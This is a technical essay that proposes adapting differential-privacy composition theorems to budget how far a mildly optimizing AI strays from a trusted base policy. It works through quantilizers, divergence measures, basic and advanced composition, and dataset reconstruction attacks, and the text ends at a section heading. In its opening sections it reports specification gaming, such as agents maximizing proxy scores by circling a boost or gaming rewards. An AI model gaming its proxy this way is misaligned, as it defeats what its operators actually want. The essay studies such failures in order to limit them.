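# Composition theorems in differential privacy as a template for budgeting optimization across decisions

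## Goodhart's law, mild optimization and the problem of repeated steps

A composition theorem bounds the total effect of several steps in terms of the effect of each one. The best-known examples come from differential privacy, a mathematical standard for limiting what published statistics reveal about any one person. The same accounting may be useful in AI safety. Some researchers in that field have proposed systems that depart only slightly from ordinary, trusted behaviour each time they act, but many slight departures can add up to a large one. An *optimization budget* would cap the total departure. Few authors have spelled out this analogy, and most of its content has to come from theorems proved for other purposes.

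### Proxies and Goodhart's law

The operators of an automated system often cannot measure what they want from it, so they give it a *proxy*, a measurable score to optimize in place of the real goal. For example, a retailer that uses software to answer complaints may want fair settlements at a reasonable cost, but what it measures is customers' satisfaction ratings. Among the replies a human clerk would normally send, those with higher ratings also serve the retailer's goal better. A clear explanation pleases customers more than a form letter and is also better service. But the highest-rated reply may be to pay the customer whether or not the complaint is genuine.

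This pattern is called *Goodhart's law*: strong selection on a proxy finds the cases where the proxy and the goal diverge. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. Machine learning has since produced many examples. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) describes a program that learned the boat-racing game Coastrunners and raised its score by circling a single boost instead of finishing the race. It also describes simulated creatures that were selected for walking speed and evolved large legs and fell over.

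*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) distinguishes four mechanisms that can produce this result. If the proxy is the goal plus noise, the top scorers are partly lucky, so a basketball coach who picks players on height alone will find them less able than the general trend suggests. If the proxy correlates with the goal but does not cause it, acting on the proxy leaves the goal untouched, as when someone carries an umbrella to make it rain. Other agents may also manipulate the proxy on purpose. The fourth mechanism, *extremal* Goodhart, matters most for mild optimization. Hard selection pushes a system out of the range in which anyone observed the correlation, into cases that behave quite differently, and weak selection may give no warning of this.

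How much harm optimizing a proxy does depends on how the proxy differs from the goal. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the tail of the discrepancy, meaning how often very large gaps occur, is critical. If the tail is long, optimizing the proxy can make the goal worse. Designers will seldom know the tail in advance because it consists of rare cases, which is a reason to limit the strength of selection as well as to improve the proxy.

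### The quantilizer and its guarantee for one decision

*Mild optimization* means improving on a trusted way of acting, such as a human's habits, while deliberately stopping short of the best-scoring option. The trusted way of acting is called the *base policy*, and it is the baseline for measuring how far a system departs from it.

A simple form of mild optimization is to accept any option whose score clears a threshold. Arbital's *Mild optimization* explains that an agent following this rule may build a second agent that maximizes, because a maximizer clears the threshold too. In 2015, Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the *quantilizer*, which samples from the top fraction q of the base policy's actions, ranked by proxy score. *New paper*, MIRI's announcement of her work, notes that a quantilizer will tend to avoid handing its decisions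 to a maximizer if doing so would be bizarre under the base policy.

Suppose the retailer's clerk answers 60% of complaints with a standard apology, 30% with an explanation, 9% with a refund, and 1% with a refund and a gift voucher, and that customer ratings rise in that order. A 0.1-quantilizer samples only from the top-rated tenth of these responses, which consists of the two kinds of refund. It keeps the clerk's proportions, so it sends the plain refund 90% of the time and the refund with a voucher 10% of the time. A maximizer would always send the refund with a voucher.

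The safety guarantee follows in two steps. Write B(a) for the probability that the base policy takes action a, and Q(a) for the probability that the quantilizer takes it. Every action above the cutoff has Q(a) = B(a)/q, because the quantilizer rescales a slice of total probability q up to 1. Every action below the cutoff has Q(a) = 0. An action that straddles the cutoff gets whatever probability the higher actions leave over. Carey shows that this remainder is never more than B(a)/q, since the straddling action and those above it together have base probability of at least q. So for every action

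Q(a) ≤ B(a)/q,

and no action becomes more than 1/q times likelier than before. Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ B(a)c(a).

The quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times the base policy's. With q = 0.1, a harm that the base policy causes with probability one in a million has a probability of at most one in 100,000 under the quantilizer. The worst case occurs when all the harm is in the top tenth.

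The derivation doesn't depend on which cost function is used, so the guarantee covers harms that nobody thought to write down, provided the base policy rarely causes them. Demski and Garrabrant state the same bound in terms of error. If the proxy overestimates the goal by at most c on average under the base policy, then choosing from the top fraction f leads to an expected overestimate of at most c/f. If no action may become more than 1/q times as likely as under the base policy, quantilization achieves the highest expected proxy score, because it raises the top actions to that cap and drops the rest. A policy that exceeds the cap on even one action loses the guarantee, because the whole cost might lie on that action.

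The guarantee depends heavily on the condition that costs are never negative. Suppose half of a base policy's actions do ten units of hidden harm and the other half do ten units of hidden good. The average hidden effect is zero, but a 0.5-quantilizer whose proxy happens to favour the harmful half will do ten units of harm every time. Carey makes the more general point that the guarantee is useful when there is a ceiling on the hidden good an action can do, and that with neither a ceiling nor a floor, only pure imitation of the base policy has any guarantee. In practice, someone also has to supply a trustworthy base policy and estimate its rate of harm. LessWrong's *Quantilization*, a reference entry on a forum for AI safety research, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a design one could build.

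### Measuring the departure from a base policy

The factor 1/q describes a quantilizer well, but other mild optimizers change the probabilities of some actions more than others, and comparing them requires a more general measure. That measure is built from the *log ratio*, which is the natural logarithm of an outcome's probability under one distribution divided by its probability under another, measured in nats. An action that becomes ten times more likely has a log ratio of ln 10, or about 2.30 nats, and one that becomes half as likely has a log ratio of about −0.69 nats.

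Two summaries of the log ratio matter most. *KL divergence* (after Kullback and Leibler) is the mean log ratio, taken over outcomes drawn from the first distribution:

KL(P‖B) = Σ P(a) ln(P(a)/B(a)).

*Max divergence* is the largest log ratio over all outcomes. The table gives both for the complaints example, for the quantilizer and for an invented "gentle" policy that shifts some weight toward the higher-rated replies but keeps all of the clerk's options.

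| Reply | Base policy | 0.1-quantilizer | Log ratio | Gentle policy | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard apology | 0.60 | 0 | −∞ | 0.30 | −0.69 |
| Explanation | 0.30 | 0 | −∞ | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Refund | 0.09 | 0.90 | 2.30 | 0.25 | 1.02 |
| Refund and voucher | 0.01 | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.05 | 1.61 |
| **KL divergence** | | | **2.30** | | **0.24** |
| **Max divergence** | | | **2.30** | | **1.61** |

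KL divergence and max divergence are equal for the quantilizer. Every reply it sends is exactly ten times as likely as under the clerk, so the mean and maximum log ratios are both ln(1/q). (Replies it never sends have zero weight in the mean.) If an action straddles the cutoff, both measures are at most ln(1/q). The gentle policy has a KL divergence of only 0.24, because its typical reply is barely more likely than under the clerk, but its max divergence is ln 5, or about 1.61, because it sends vouchers five times as often.

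The gap matters for safety because the cost guarantee depends on the max divergence. If a policy's max divergence from the base policy is D, its expected cost is at most e^D times the base policy's, by the same two-step argument as before. The gentle policy's expected cost is therefore at most five times the base policy's. Its low KL divergence does not improve that bound, since a harm confined to vouchers would become five times likelier. Both measures take the optimizer first and the base policy second. Swapping them would give infinity for the quantilizer, because the clerk sends apologies that the quantilizer never sends.

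### Ten mild choices in a row

Now suppose the software answers ten complaints instead of one, quantilizing each time with q = 0.1. Each reply is one that the clerk sends in the normal course of business. But the clerk gives a refund in only one case out of ten, while the quantilizer gives one every time. If the cases are independent, the base policy would produce ten refunds in a row only once in ten billion tries.

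Probabilities of independent steps multiply, so log ratios add. Ten steps at 2.30 nats come to about 23 nats, and the factor in the cost guarantee for the whole sequence grows from ten to ten billion. If a harm depends on the sequence as a whole and the base policy causes it with probability one in a million, the quantilizer's bound on that probability is one in 100,000 after one step. After six steps the bound reaches 1 and no longer limits the harm.

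Not every harm behaves this way. If each of the clerk's replies carries a separate risk of one in a million, ten quantilized replies carry an expected total of at most one in 10,000, against one in 100,000 for the clerk, so the factor is still ten. The problem is harm that arises from the combination of replies. One refund to a dishonest customer costs the retailer little. If the retailer refunds every complaint, word may get around, and it could learn almost nothing about what happens next from years of watching the clerk, because the clerk never acted like that for long enough. This is extremal Goodhart again, reached through a series of steps that each look moderate.

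One solution is to quantilize once over entire sequences. The system would rank all possible runs of ten replies by total score and draw from the top tenth, measured by probability under the base policy, which restores the factor of ten. Carey's experiments with quantilizers took roughly this approach, treating a whole episode as the unit of choice in three simulated tasks, a car between two hills, a hopping robot and a pinball game. The quantilizers learned by imitating the recorded human attempts with the highest proxy scores. They beat the agents that maximized the proxy on all three tasks, because every maximizer gamed its score. Compared with imitation of all the recordings, they did substantially better only on the hopping robot, at q = 0.01, and somewhat worse on the other two tasks.

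*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt et al., 2017) proves a guarantee that holds over a long run when the observed reward is false in some states. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, the quantilizing agent's average shortfall is at most about 0.06. In the simple case the paper analyses, however, the agent can stay in any state, so after initial exploration the long run amounts to a single choice of where to settle.

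A system that must answer the first complaint before seeing the second cannot easily rank whole futures in this way. It needs a rule for each step that still provides some guarantee about the total. When MIRI announced Taylor's paper, which shows that ordinary quantilizers do poorly in repeated games, it acknowledged this gap and left open whether some variant could fix the problem.

Differential privacy faced the same difficulty with repeated queries. One noisy answer about a database reveals very little about any person, but thousands of answers together can reveal a great deal. Theorists assign each answer a privacy loss, which is itself a log ratio between two probability distributions, and they have proved bounds on how these losses accumulate. Their theorems are therefore a natural candidate for budgeting a mild optimizer's departures from its base policy.

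## How differential privacy adds up losses against a budget

Comparing two counts of many people can expose one of them, even if neither count is sensitive by itself. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, gives the example of an employer that pays for its staff's health care and so receives regular figures on how many employees are in treatment for cancer. If the figure goes up on the day one employee takes time off for a medical appointment, the employer can guess that this employee has been diagnosed with cancer.

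### How accurate answers reconstruct a dataset

In 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that counts can expose almost everyone in a dataset, even if every count contains an error. They considered n people, each with a yes-or-no secret, such as whether they have a certain illness. An attacker knows everything about these people except the secrets, and can ask how many of those with given characteristics have the illness, but can't pick anyone out by name. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains two attacks that work in this setting.

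In the simpler attack, the attacker asks how many people are sick in every possible group. Suppose there are 1,000 people and each answer is off by at most 50. The attacker writes down any list of 1,000 guesses that agrees with all the answers to within 50. At most 200 of the guesses can be wrong. If more than 200 were wrong, the list would mark either more than 100 sick people as healthy or more than 100 healthy people as sick. In the first case, the attacker has asked about the group made up of exactly those sick people. Its true count is over 100, but its count according to the list is zero. No answer can be within 50 of both numbers, so the attacker would have rejected the list. The same argument works in the second case. In general, if there are n people and each answer is off by at most αn, the attacker gets at most 4αn secrets wrong.

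This attack needs 2^n questions, which is too many to ask even for 1,000 people. Another attack by Dinur and Nissim needs only a number of random questions proportional to n, and a computer can find the guesses quickly, but it works only if the errors are well below the square root of n. For a million people, that means errors well below 1,000, or 0.1% of the population.

Such attacks also work in practice. Some of the researchers behind *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* reconstructed data from Diffix, a family of commercial systems designed to prevent this. The US Census Bureau attacked some of its own 2010 data and, according to the blog *Ted is writing things*, succeeded far more than it expected. The result persuaded the Bureau to use differential privacy for the 2020 census.

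*Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2006) describes an early defence that allowed far fewer than n questions and added a little noise to each answer. But a limit on the number of questions does not account for some revealing much more than others. The paper introduced a measure of what each answer reveals, which is the basis of differential privacy.

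### Privacy loss, epsilon and delta

Two datasets are *neighbours* if one contains everything in the other plus the data of one more person. (Some authors let one person's entry change instead, which can alter the figures by up to a factor of two.) A *mechanism* is a randomized procedure that takes a dataset and publishes an output. Write P(y) for the probability that it publishes the output y when a certain person's data are in the dataset, and P′(y) for the probability when they are not. The *privacy loss* of y is

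ln( P(y) / P′(y) ).

This loss is a log ratio like the one between an optimizer and its base policy, with two datasets in place of two policies. By Bayes' rule, someone who sees y should multiply their odds that the person is in the dataset by P(y)/P′(y), so a loss of zero leaves the odds unchanged and a loss of ln 2 doubles them.

A mechanism is *ε-differentially private* if the privacy loss lies between −ε and ε for every output and every pair of neighbours. Equivalently, the max divergence between the two output distributions is at most ε in both directions. With ε = 0.1, no output can raise anyone's odds that the data came from one neighbour rather than the other by more than a factor of about 1.11. Dwork and colleagues treat the acceptable level of ε as a policy choice that the mathematics does not determine.

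The definition uses a ratio because a small difference in probabilities can hide a serious breach. For example, a mechanism might pick one person at random out of a million and publish that person's full record. Adding someone to the dataset changes the probability of any event by only about one in a million, yet somebody always loses all their privacy. The ratio reveals this breach because, if the published record belongs to the added person, the output would have been impossible without their data, which makes the privacy loss infinite.

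Some useful mechanisms exceed any fixed cap on very rare occasions. For these there is a weaker standard with a second number, δ. A mechanism is *(ε, δ)-differentially private* if, for every set S of outputs and every pair of neighbours,

P(S) ≤ e^ε P′(S) + δ.

A mechanism meets this standard if its privacy loss is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, so δ is roughly the probability that the loss exceeds ε. δ must be far below one divided by the number of people in the dataset, because a mechanism that publishes one random person's record from a dataset of a million people meets the standard with ε = 0 and δ of about one in a million.

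Differential privacy limits only the consequences of including a person's own data. Dwork and colleagues describe Alice, a known smoker, and a study that finds a strong link between smoking and lung disease. Anyone who reads the study can conclude that Alice is at high risk, but they would conclude the same if she had not taken part. The protection is also weaker for groups. Removing a family of four from a dataset takes four steps between neighbouring datasets, so the cap on privacy loss for the family as a whole is 4ε.

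### Randomized response and the Laplace mechanism

*Randomized response* is a survey technique that social scientists developed for embarrassing questions. Each respondent tosses a fair coin in private. On tails they answer truthfully. On heads they toss again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone whose true answer is yes therefore answers "yes" with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, and someone whose true answer is no answers "yes" with probability 1/4. A truthful answer is three times as likely as a false one, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.10.

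The survey still produces useful totals. If a fraction p of the population has the trait, the expected share of "yes" answers is 1/4 + p/2. When 35% of a large sample answer "yes", the researcher can infer that p is about 20%.

Suppose a researcher asks the same person the same question ten times, and the person tosses new coins each time. Each "yes" triples the odds that the person has the trait, and each "no" divides them by three. Ten answers can therefore shift the odds by a factor of up to 3^10 = 59,049. If the researcher initially put the chance of the trait at 1%, one "yes" would raise it to about 3%, and the person could still plausibly deny having the trait, but ten would raise it to 99.8%.

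The *Laplace mechanism* adds random noise to numerical answers, much as randomized response randomizes yes-or-no answers. The noise is scaled to the query's *sensitivity*, Δ, which is the most that one person's data can change the true answer. A count has a sensitivity of 1 because adding someone raises it by at most 1. The probability density of noise z is proportional to e^(−ε|z|/Δ). If the true answer moves by at most Δ, its distance from any published number also changes by at most Δ, so the density at that number changes by a factor of at most e^ε, as the definition requires.

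For a count with ε = 0.1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 14, whatever the size of the dataset. It would swamp a count of 20 patients but hardly affect a count of 200,000. The noise also protects the employee in Steinke's example. If each figure has its own noise, the noise in the difference between two figures has a standard deviation of about 20, which hides a true change of one.

But noise of a fixed size doesn't protect anyone if the number of questions is unlimited. If the employer could request the same count 10,000 times with fresh noise each time, the average of the answers would have a standard deviation of only about 0.14. Rounding the average to the nearest whole number would almost certainly give the exact count.

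### Basic composition

Suppose an analyst asks k questions, and the mechanism that answers question j is εⱼ-differentially private. *Basic composition* is the theorem that the k answers together are (ε₁ + … + εₖ)-differentially private. Steinke proves it for mechanisms that run independently. *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2016) states a stronger form, which lets the analyst choose each question after seeing the earlier answers. The proof of this form is almost as short.

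Take any pair of neighbouring datasets and any list of answers y₁, …, yₖ. The probability of the whole list is a product of conditional probabilities:

P(y₁, …, yₖ) = P(y₁) × P(y₂ | y₁) × … × P(yₖ | y₁, …, yₖ₋₁).

The same is true of P′. Dividing one product by the other, factor by factor, gives

P(y₁, …, yₖ) / P′(y₁, …, yₖ) = P(y₁)/P′(y₁) × P(y₂ | y₁)/P′(y₂ | y₁) × … × P(yₖ | y₁, …, yₖ₋₁)/P′(yₖ | y₁, …, yₖ₋₁).

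Each factor on the right compares the output of a single mechanism on the two datasets, given the same earlier answers. The factor for question j is therefore at most e^(εⱼ). Multiplying these caps together gives

P(y₁, …, yₖ) / P′(y₁, …, yₖ) ≤ e^(ε₁) × … × e^(εₖ) = e^(ε₁ + … + εₖ).

The privacy loss of the whole list is the logarithm of this ratio, so it is at most ε₁ + … + εₖ. Swapping the two datasets gives the same bound.

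The same bound holds when the analyst chooses each question based on earlier answers. Suppose she first asks how many employees have cancer. If the answer is above 20, she asks for the figure in one department, and otherwise she asks about diabetes. If the list of answers is "26, then 4", she would have asked about the department after seeing 26 on either dataset. The second factor therefore compares the same mechanism on two neighbouring datasets, and its cap applies as before. Her strategy affects which lists are likely, but it cannot raise the ratio for any list above the bound. Any random choices of her own have the same probability under both datasets, so they cancel out.

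The argument would fail if the analyst could see the raw data, because her next question might then differ between the two datasets even after identical answers. The theorem also assumes that the number of questions and the epsilon for each are fixed in advance, a restriction that Rogers and colleagues set out to remove. The proof works for any two processes P and P′ that produce the same kind of sequence, whether or not they come from datasets, as long as the ratio at each step is capped regardless of what came before.

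If the mechanisms have deltas, these also add up. The chance that at least one cap fails is at most the sum of each cap's chance of failing, so 1,000 answers with δ = 10^−9 each have a total δ of at most one in a million.

### Post-processing

Composition accounts for each new query to the data, but analyzing the answers afterwards adds no privacy loss. By the *post-processing* property, if a mechanism is (ε, δ)-differentially private, then so is any result that someone computes from its output without using the data again.

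To prove this, let f be any fixed calculation on the output, let S be any set of results, and let T be the set of outputs that f maps into S. The final result lies in S exactly when the mechanism's output lies in T, so the two events have the same probability. The definition limits the probability of T to e^ε P′(T) + δ, so the same limit holds for S. A randomized calculation amounts to choosing at random among fixed calculations. The limit holds for each of them, so it also holds for their average.

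Post-processing explains why the respondent in the coin-tossing survey could protect herself against repeated questions. If she tosses the coins once, writes down the answer and reads it out ten times, the last nine replies are copies of the first. The total loss is still ln 3, whereas tossing the coins again for each reply would have allowed a loss of up to 10 ln 3.

The condition about not touching the data is easy to break by accident. Suppose a statistician finds a noisy count too far from the truth and redraws the noise until the count looks reasonable. Each draw may follow the Laplace mechanism, but the decision to accept it depends on the true count, so the published number no longer has the original guarantee.

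The same property also limits harm. An insurer might use a published table to set premiums, and its decision might cost someone money. Because the decision is computed from the output, each possible consequence is at most e^ε times as likely as it would be without that person's data (taking δ = 0). The quantilizer's cost guarantee therefore applies here too, with e^ε in place of 1/q.

### Spending a privacy budget

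Composition and post-processing together justify the idea of a *privacy budget*. The data holder caps the total loss, subtracts the epsilon of each answer, and stops answering when nothing is left. Composition ensures that the sum of these epsilons covers every way of combining the answers. Post-processing ensures that later analysis of the published figures, however clever, adds no further loss. Without it, a new attack could push the total over the cap long after the last answer. Gaboardi and Stoughton add in their course slides, *Formal Methods in Security and Privacy*, that post-processing allows the public release of results.

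Steinke notes that giving one part of a system a larger share of the privacy budget makes that part more accurate and leaves less for the others, so the designer has to judge which parts matter most. With a total of ε = 1, a health agency could allot 0.5 to its count of cancer patients and 0.1 to each of five other counts. The cancer count would then have noise with a standard deviation of about 2.8, and the others about 14.

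An analyst can also use less of the budget by wording a question differently. Gaboardi and Stoughton give the example of a dataset that records three yes-or-no facts about each person, which makes eight possible combinations. Suppose an analyst orders the combinations and wants to know, for each one, how many people have that combination or an earlier one. Asking for the eight running totals directly counts against the budget eight times, since one person may affect all of them. If the whole budget is 1, each total gets an epsilon of 1/8 and noise with a standard deviation of about 11.

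The analyst could instead ask how many people have each combination. Each person has exactly one, so adding a person changes only one of the eight counts. When mechanisms work on separate groups of people, the total loss is the largest of the individual losses, not their sum, provided the division into groups doesn't depend on the data. Gaboardi and Stoughton call this *parallel composition*. Each count can therefore use the full epsilon of 1, which reduces its standard deviation to about 1.4. Adding up the counts to get the running totals is post-processing, so it adds no privacy loss. Even the last total, which contains the noise of all eight counts, has a standard deviation of only 4.

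Losses also add up across organisations. If a hospital and an insurer each release figures about the same person with ε = 0.5, the combined loss is at most 1, even if neither knows about the other's release. But neither can be sure that the person's total loss stays below any particular cap, because it may not know what others have released.

When one person may affect every answer, basic composition uses up a budget quickly. A total ε of 1 allows 100 counts at ε = 0.01 each, and the noise in each count then has a standard deviation of about 141. Steinke shows that no theorem can give a smaller total if the cap must hold for every possible output. Suppose one person belongs to all 100 groups and every published figure is above the true count. Each figure is then exactly e^0.01 times as likely with the person as without, and the 100 factors multiply to e. But that outcome requires all 100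 noise terms to be positive, which has a probability of 2^−100. A data holder who accepts a small δ can ignore cases this rare, and the total then grows much more slowly than the sum of the epsilons.

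## Advanced composition: why small losses add up more slowly

*Advanced composition* theorems give bounds on total privacy loss that are well below the sum of the epsilons when a small δ is allowed. This is possible because positive and negative losses largely cancel over a long series of answers.

### Privacy loss as a random variable

In a survey that uses randomized response with ε = 0.1, each respondent tells the truth with probability e^0.1/(e^0.1 + 1), or about 52.5%, and otherwise gives the false answer. If a respondent who has the trait the survey asks about answers "yes", the privacy loss is 0.1, because that answer is e^0.1 times as likely from her as from someone without the trait. If she answers "no", the loss is −0.1, because her answer points an observer toward the wrong conclusion.

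Suppose she answers 100 times and tosses new coins each time. Basic composition caps her total loss at 10, which she would reach only by answering "yes" every time. On average she says "yes" 52.5 times and "no" 47.5 times. Each "no" cancels a "yes", so the surplus of five leaves an average total loss of 0.5. The standard deviation is about 1, so the total usually lies between −1.5 and 2.5.

In general, the privacy loss of an output drawn from P, the distribution with the person's data included, is a random variable Z. Its mean is the KL divergence of P from P′, and its largest possible value is the max divergence. The total loss of k answers is the sum Z₁ + … + Zₖ. Basic composition replaces each term with its maximum, while advanced composition uses their means and spread.

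### Why the mean is at most ε²/2

Suppose a mechanism is ε-differentially private, so that Z always lies between −ε and ε. The probabilities under P′ must add up to 1, and this restricts Z further:

E[e^(−Z)] = Σ P(y) × P′(y)/P(y) = Σ P′(y) = 1.

If the loss were always positive, e^(−Z) would always be below 1 and could not have a mean of 1. So some outputs must have negative losses to offset the positive ones.

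A short derivation shows how closely they offset. The curve e^(−z) is convex, so between −ε and ε it lies below the straight line that joins its two endpoints:

e^(−z) ≤ (e^ε + e^(−ε))/2 − (z/ε) × (e^ε − e^(−ε))/2.

Put Z in place of z and take the mean of both sides. The left side becomes 1, and rearranging gives

E[Z] ≤ ε(e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1) ≤ ε²/2.

Steinke derives the ε²/2 bound differently. Smith (2025) calculates in *Lecture 10* that the middle expression is the exact mean for randomized response, so no bound smaller than that expression can hold for every ε-differentially private mechanism.

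For ε = 0.1, the mean loss is at most 0.005, one-twentieth of the cap. The Laplace mechanism's mean loss is close to this limit, at about 0.0048. The mean is a larger share of the cap when ε is large. In the coin-tossing survey, where ε = ln 3, it is about 0.55, or half the cap.

The derivation needs the lower bound of −ε as well as the upper bound of ε, so it doesn't automatically extend to a quantilizer, which gives some actions zero probability.

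### The advanced composition theorem

The mean of the total loss is at most kε²/2. It remains to bound how far the total can rise above that.

If an analyst chooses each question after seeing earlier answers, those answers can affect which mechanism comes next, so the losses are not independent. But the cap of ε still applies to each mechanism, so the next loss has a mean of at most ε²/2 after any history. If we subtract from each loss its mean given the history, the running total of the differences is a *martingale*, which means its expected next change is always zero, like that of a gambler's winnings in a fair game. A martingale whose changes are all small is unlikely to move far from its starting value.

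The proof of this uses *Hoeffding's lemma*. If a random variable Z lies between −ε and ε and has mean μ, then for every number t,

E[e^(tZ)] ≤ e^(tμ + t²ε²/2).

The proof bounds the logarithm of the left side as a function of t. At t = 0, the logarithm equals zero and has slope μ. Its second derivative is always the variance of some variable confined to the same interval, so it can't exceed ε². Integrating this bound twice gives the lemma.

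The lemma applies to each step given the history, with μ at most ε²/2. Multiplying the bounds for k steps shows that the total loss Z satisfies, for every positive t,

E[e^(tZ)] ≤ e^(tkε²/2 + t²kε²/2).

A positive random variable exceeds any given level with a probability of at most its mean divided by that level. Applying this rule to e^(tZ) gives, for any a > 0,

Pr(Z > kε²/2 + a) ≤ e^(t²kε²/2 − ta).

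The best choice of t is a/(kε²), which makes the right side e^(−a²/(2kε²)). This equals δ when a = ε√(2k ln(1/δ)). With probability at least 1 − δ, the total loss is therefore at most

ε√(2k ln(1/δ)) + kε²/2.

Steinke proves the theorem in this form. Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan proved the original version in 2010, with a slightly larger second term. They showed that k mechanisms, each ε-differentially private, are together (ε′, δ)-differentially private for

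ε′ = ε√(2k ln(1/δ)) + kε(e^ε − 1).

For 100 answers at ε = 0.1 and δ = 10^−6, the first term is 5.26 and the second is 1.05, for a total of about 6.3. For 10,000 answers at ε = 0.01, the terms are 5.26 and 1.01, so the total is again about 6.3. The next table compares the totals for these cases and two others with the totals from basic composition.

| Answers | ε for each | Basic composition | 2010 theorem, δ = 10^−6 |
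|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 10 | 6.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 100 | 6.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 10 | 0.54 |

The totals in the second and third rows match because they depend almost entirely on kε², which is 1 in both rows. The second and fourth rows have the same sum of epsilons, but the fourth spreads it over 100 times as many answers, which makes its total about 12 times smaller.

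The first row shows that the theorem does not help with a short series. At ε = 0.1 and this δ, it gives a smaller bound than simple addition only from the 35th answer on. Both bounds are valid, so a data holder can always use the smaller one.

When the epsilons differ, Steinke's version replaces kε² with the sum of their squares. The health agency that allots 0.5 to one count and 0.1 to each of five others would get a total epsilon of about 3.0 from this formula, so it should use basic composition, which gives 1.

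Advanced composition allows much less noise when there are many answers. Under basic composition, releasing 100 counts with a total ε of 1 requires adding noise with a standard deviation of about 141 to each count. Accepting a δ of 10^−6 reduces that to about 76. For 10,000 counts, the standard deviation falls from about 14,100 to about 760.

The total grows with the square root of k only at first. The mean loss grows in proportion to k, and at ε = 0.1 it exceeds the allowance for random variation after about 11,000 answers. After that, the total grows almost linearly, but at a rate approaching 0.005 per answer instead of 0.1.

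Steinke presents a theorem by Bun, Ullman and Vadhan showing that even a cleverer mechanism can't avoid the square-root growth. For a fixed ε and a small enough δ, any private mechanism that answers k counts must, on some dataset, have an average error that grows at least in proportion to √k, until the errors reach a sizeable fraction of the dataset's size. The proof measures how strongly the published answers correlate with each person's record. Accurate answers to many questions must have a large total correlation with the records, but privacy keeps the correlation with any one record small. Attackers use the same kind of correlation to find out whether someone's data are in a dataset.

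### What delta costs

The loss can exceed the smaller total, though only with a small probability. In the example with 100 answers, the probability that it exceeds 6.3 is at most one in a million. Lowering this probability, δ, raises the total slowly, because δ enters the formula through the square root of a logarithm. If the data holder wants a probability of one in a trillion instead, the total rises from 6.3 to about 8.5.

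δ alone doesn't show how bad a failure would be. *Rényi Differential Privacy* (Mironov, 2017) describes two kinds of failure that can satisfy the same (ε, δ) standard. Privacy may get gradually worse, so that a loss slightly over ε has probability of about δ/2, a larger loss δ/4, and so on. Or the mechanism may reveal the secret completely with probability δ. The mechanism that publishes one random person's full record fails in the second way, and its mean privacy loss is infinite even though it almost always reveals nothing about a given person.

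If the loss at every step is strictly capped at ε, advanced composition fails only gradually. The total loss from the 100 answers can never exceed 10, because basic composition still applies, and the tail bound puts the chance of a loss above 8 at less than one in a trillion. For randomized response, the chance of a loss above 6.3 is below one in a billion, so the theorem is quite cautious.

If the individual steps have deltas of their own, these still add up as in basic composition, and their sum is added to the theorem's own δ. The steps' share of the total may be the chance of a complete privacy breach.

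### The exact optimum and its cost

The 2010 theorem left open how much smaller the total could be. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2015), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, found the exact answer for steps with equal losses. They treat privacy as a limit on an attacker who sees the output and has to guess which of two neighbouring datasets produced it. The attacker can make two kinds of error, a false alarm and a missed detection. A mechanism is (ε, δ)-differentially private exactly when every guessing rule satisfies

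Pr(false alarm) + e^ε × Pr(missed detection) ≥ 1 − δ,

and the same inequality with the two errors swapped. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, an attacker who makes both errors equally often must be wrong at least 47.5% of the time.

That is exactly the error rate of someone who believes a single randomized response, and the match is not a coincidence. For any two neighbouring datasets, a person who sees only a randomized response can imitate any other mechanism with the same ε. Let P and P′ be the output distributions to imitate, and define

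A = (e^ε P − P′)/(e^ε − 1) and B = (e^ε P′ − P)/(e^ε − 1).

The caps on the privacy loss ensure that neither A nor B is negative, and each adds up to 1, so both are probability distributions. The imitator draws an output from A if the response points to the first dataset and from B if it points to the second. If the data come from the first dataset, the response points to it with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1), and the resulting mixture of A and B is exactly P. Likewise, the mixture is exactly P′ if the data come from the second dataset.

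Any ε-differentially private mechanism can be imitated by post-processing the output of randomized response with the same ε, so it reveals no more than randomized response does. The same holds for a series of mechanisms, because the post-processing at each step can depend on the earlier outputs. If each step is (ε, δ)-differentially private, the worst case is randomized response that also reveals the true answer with probability δ.

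The worst series of k answers is therefore a series of k biased coin tosses. If ℓ answers are true and k − ℓ are false, the loss is (2ℓ − k)ε. For a total cap of E, the smallest valid δ (when the individual steps have none) is

δ = Σ C(k, ℓ) × e^(ℓε)/(1 + e^ε)^k × max(0, 1 − e^(E − (2ℓ − k)ε)),

where C(k, ℓ) is the number of ways to choose ℓ items out of k and the sum runs over ℓ from 0 to k. The first two factors give the probability of ℓ true answers. The last factor counts only the part of that probability that breaks the cap, so a loss barely above E contributes very little.

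At δ = 10^−6, this formula gives a total of about 4.8 for 100 answers at ε = 0.1, compared with 6.3 from the 2010 theorem. For 10,000 answers at ε = 0.01, it gives about 4.9.

When the losses are unequal, the exact total is much harder to compute. A hundred unequal losses can add up to as many as 2^100 different totals, compared with only 101 for equal losses. Murtagh and Vadhan proved in 2016 that computing the exact optimum is *#P-complete*, which means it is as hard as counting the solutions to a logical puzzle. Nobody knows a fast method for any #P-complete problem. According to Steinke, Murtagh and Vadhan also showed that a computer can approximate the optimum to any desired precision in reasonable time, so the difficulty matters little in practice.

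### Rényi accounting

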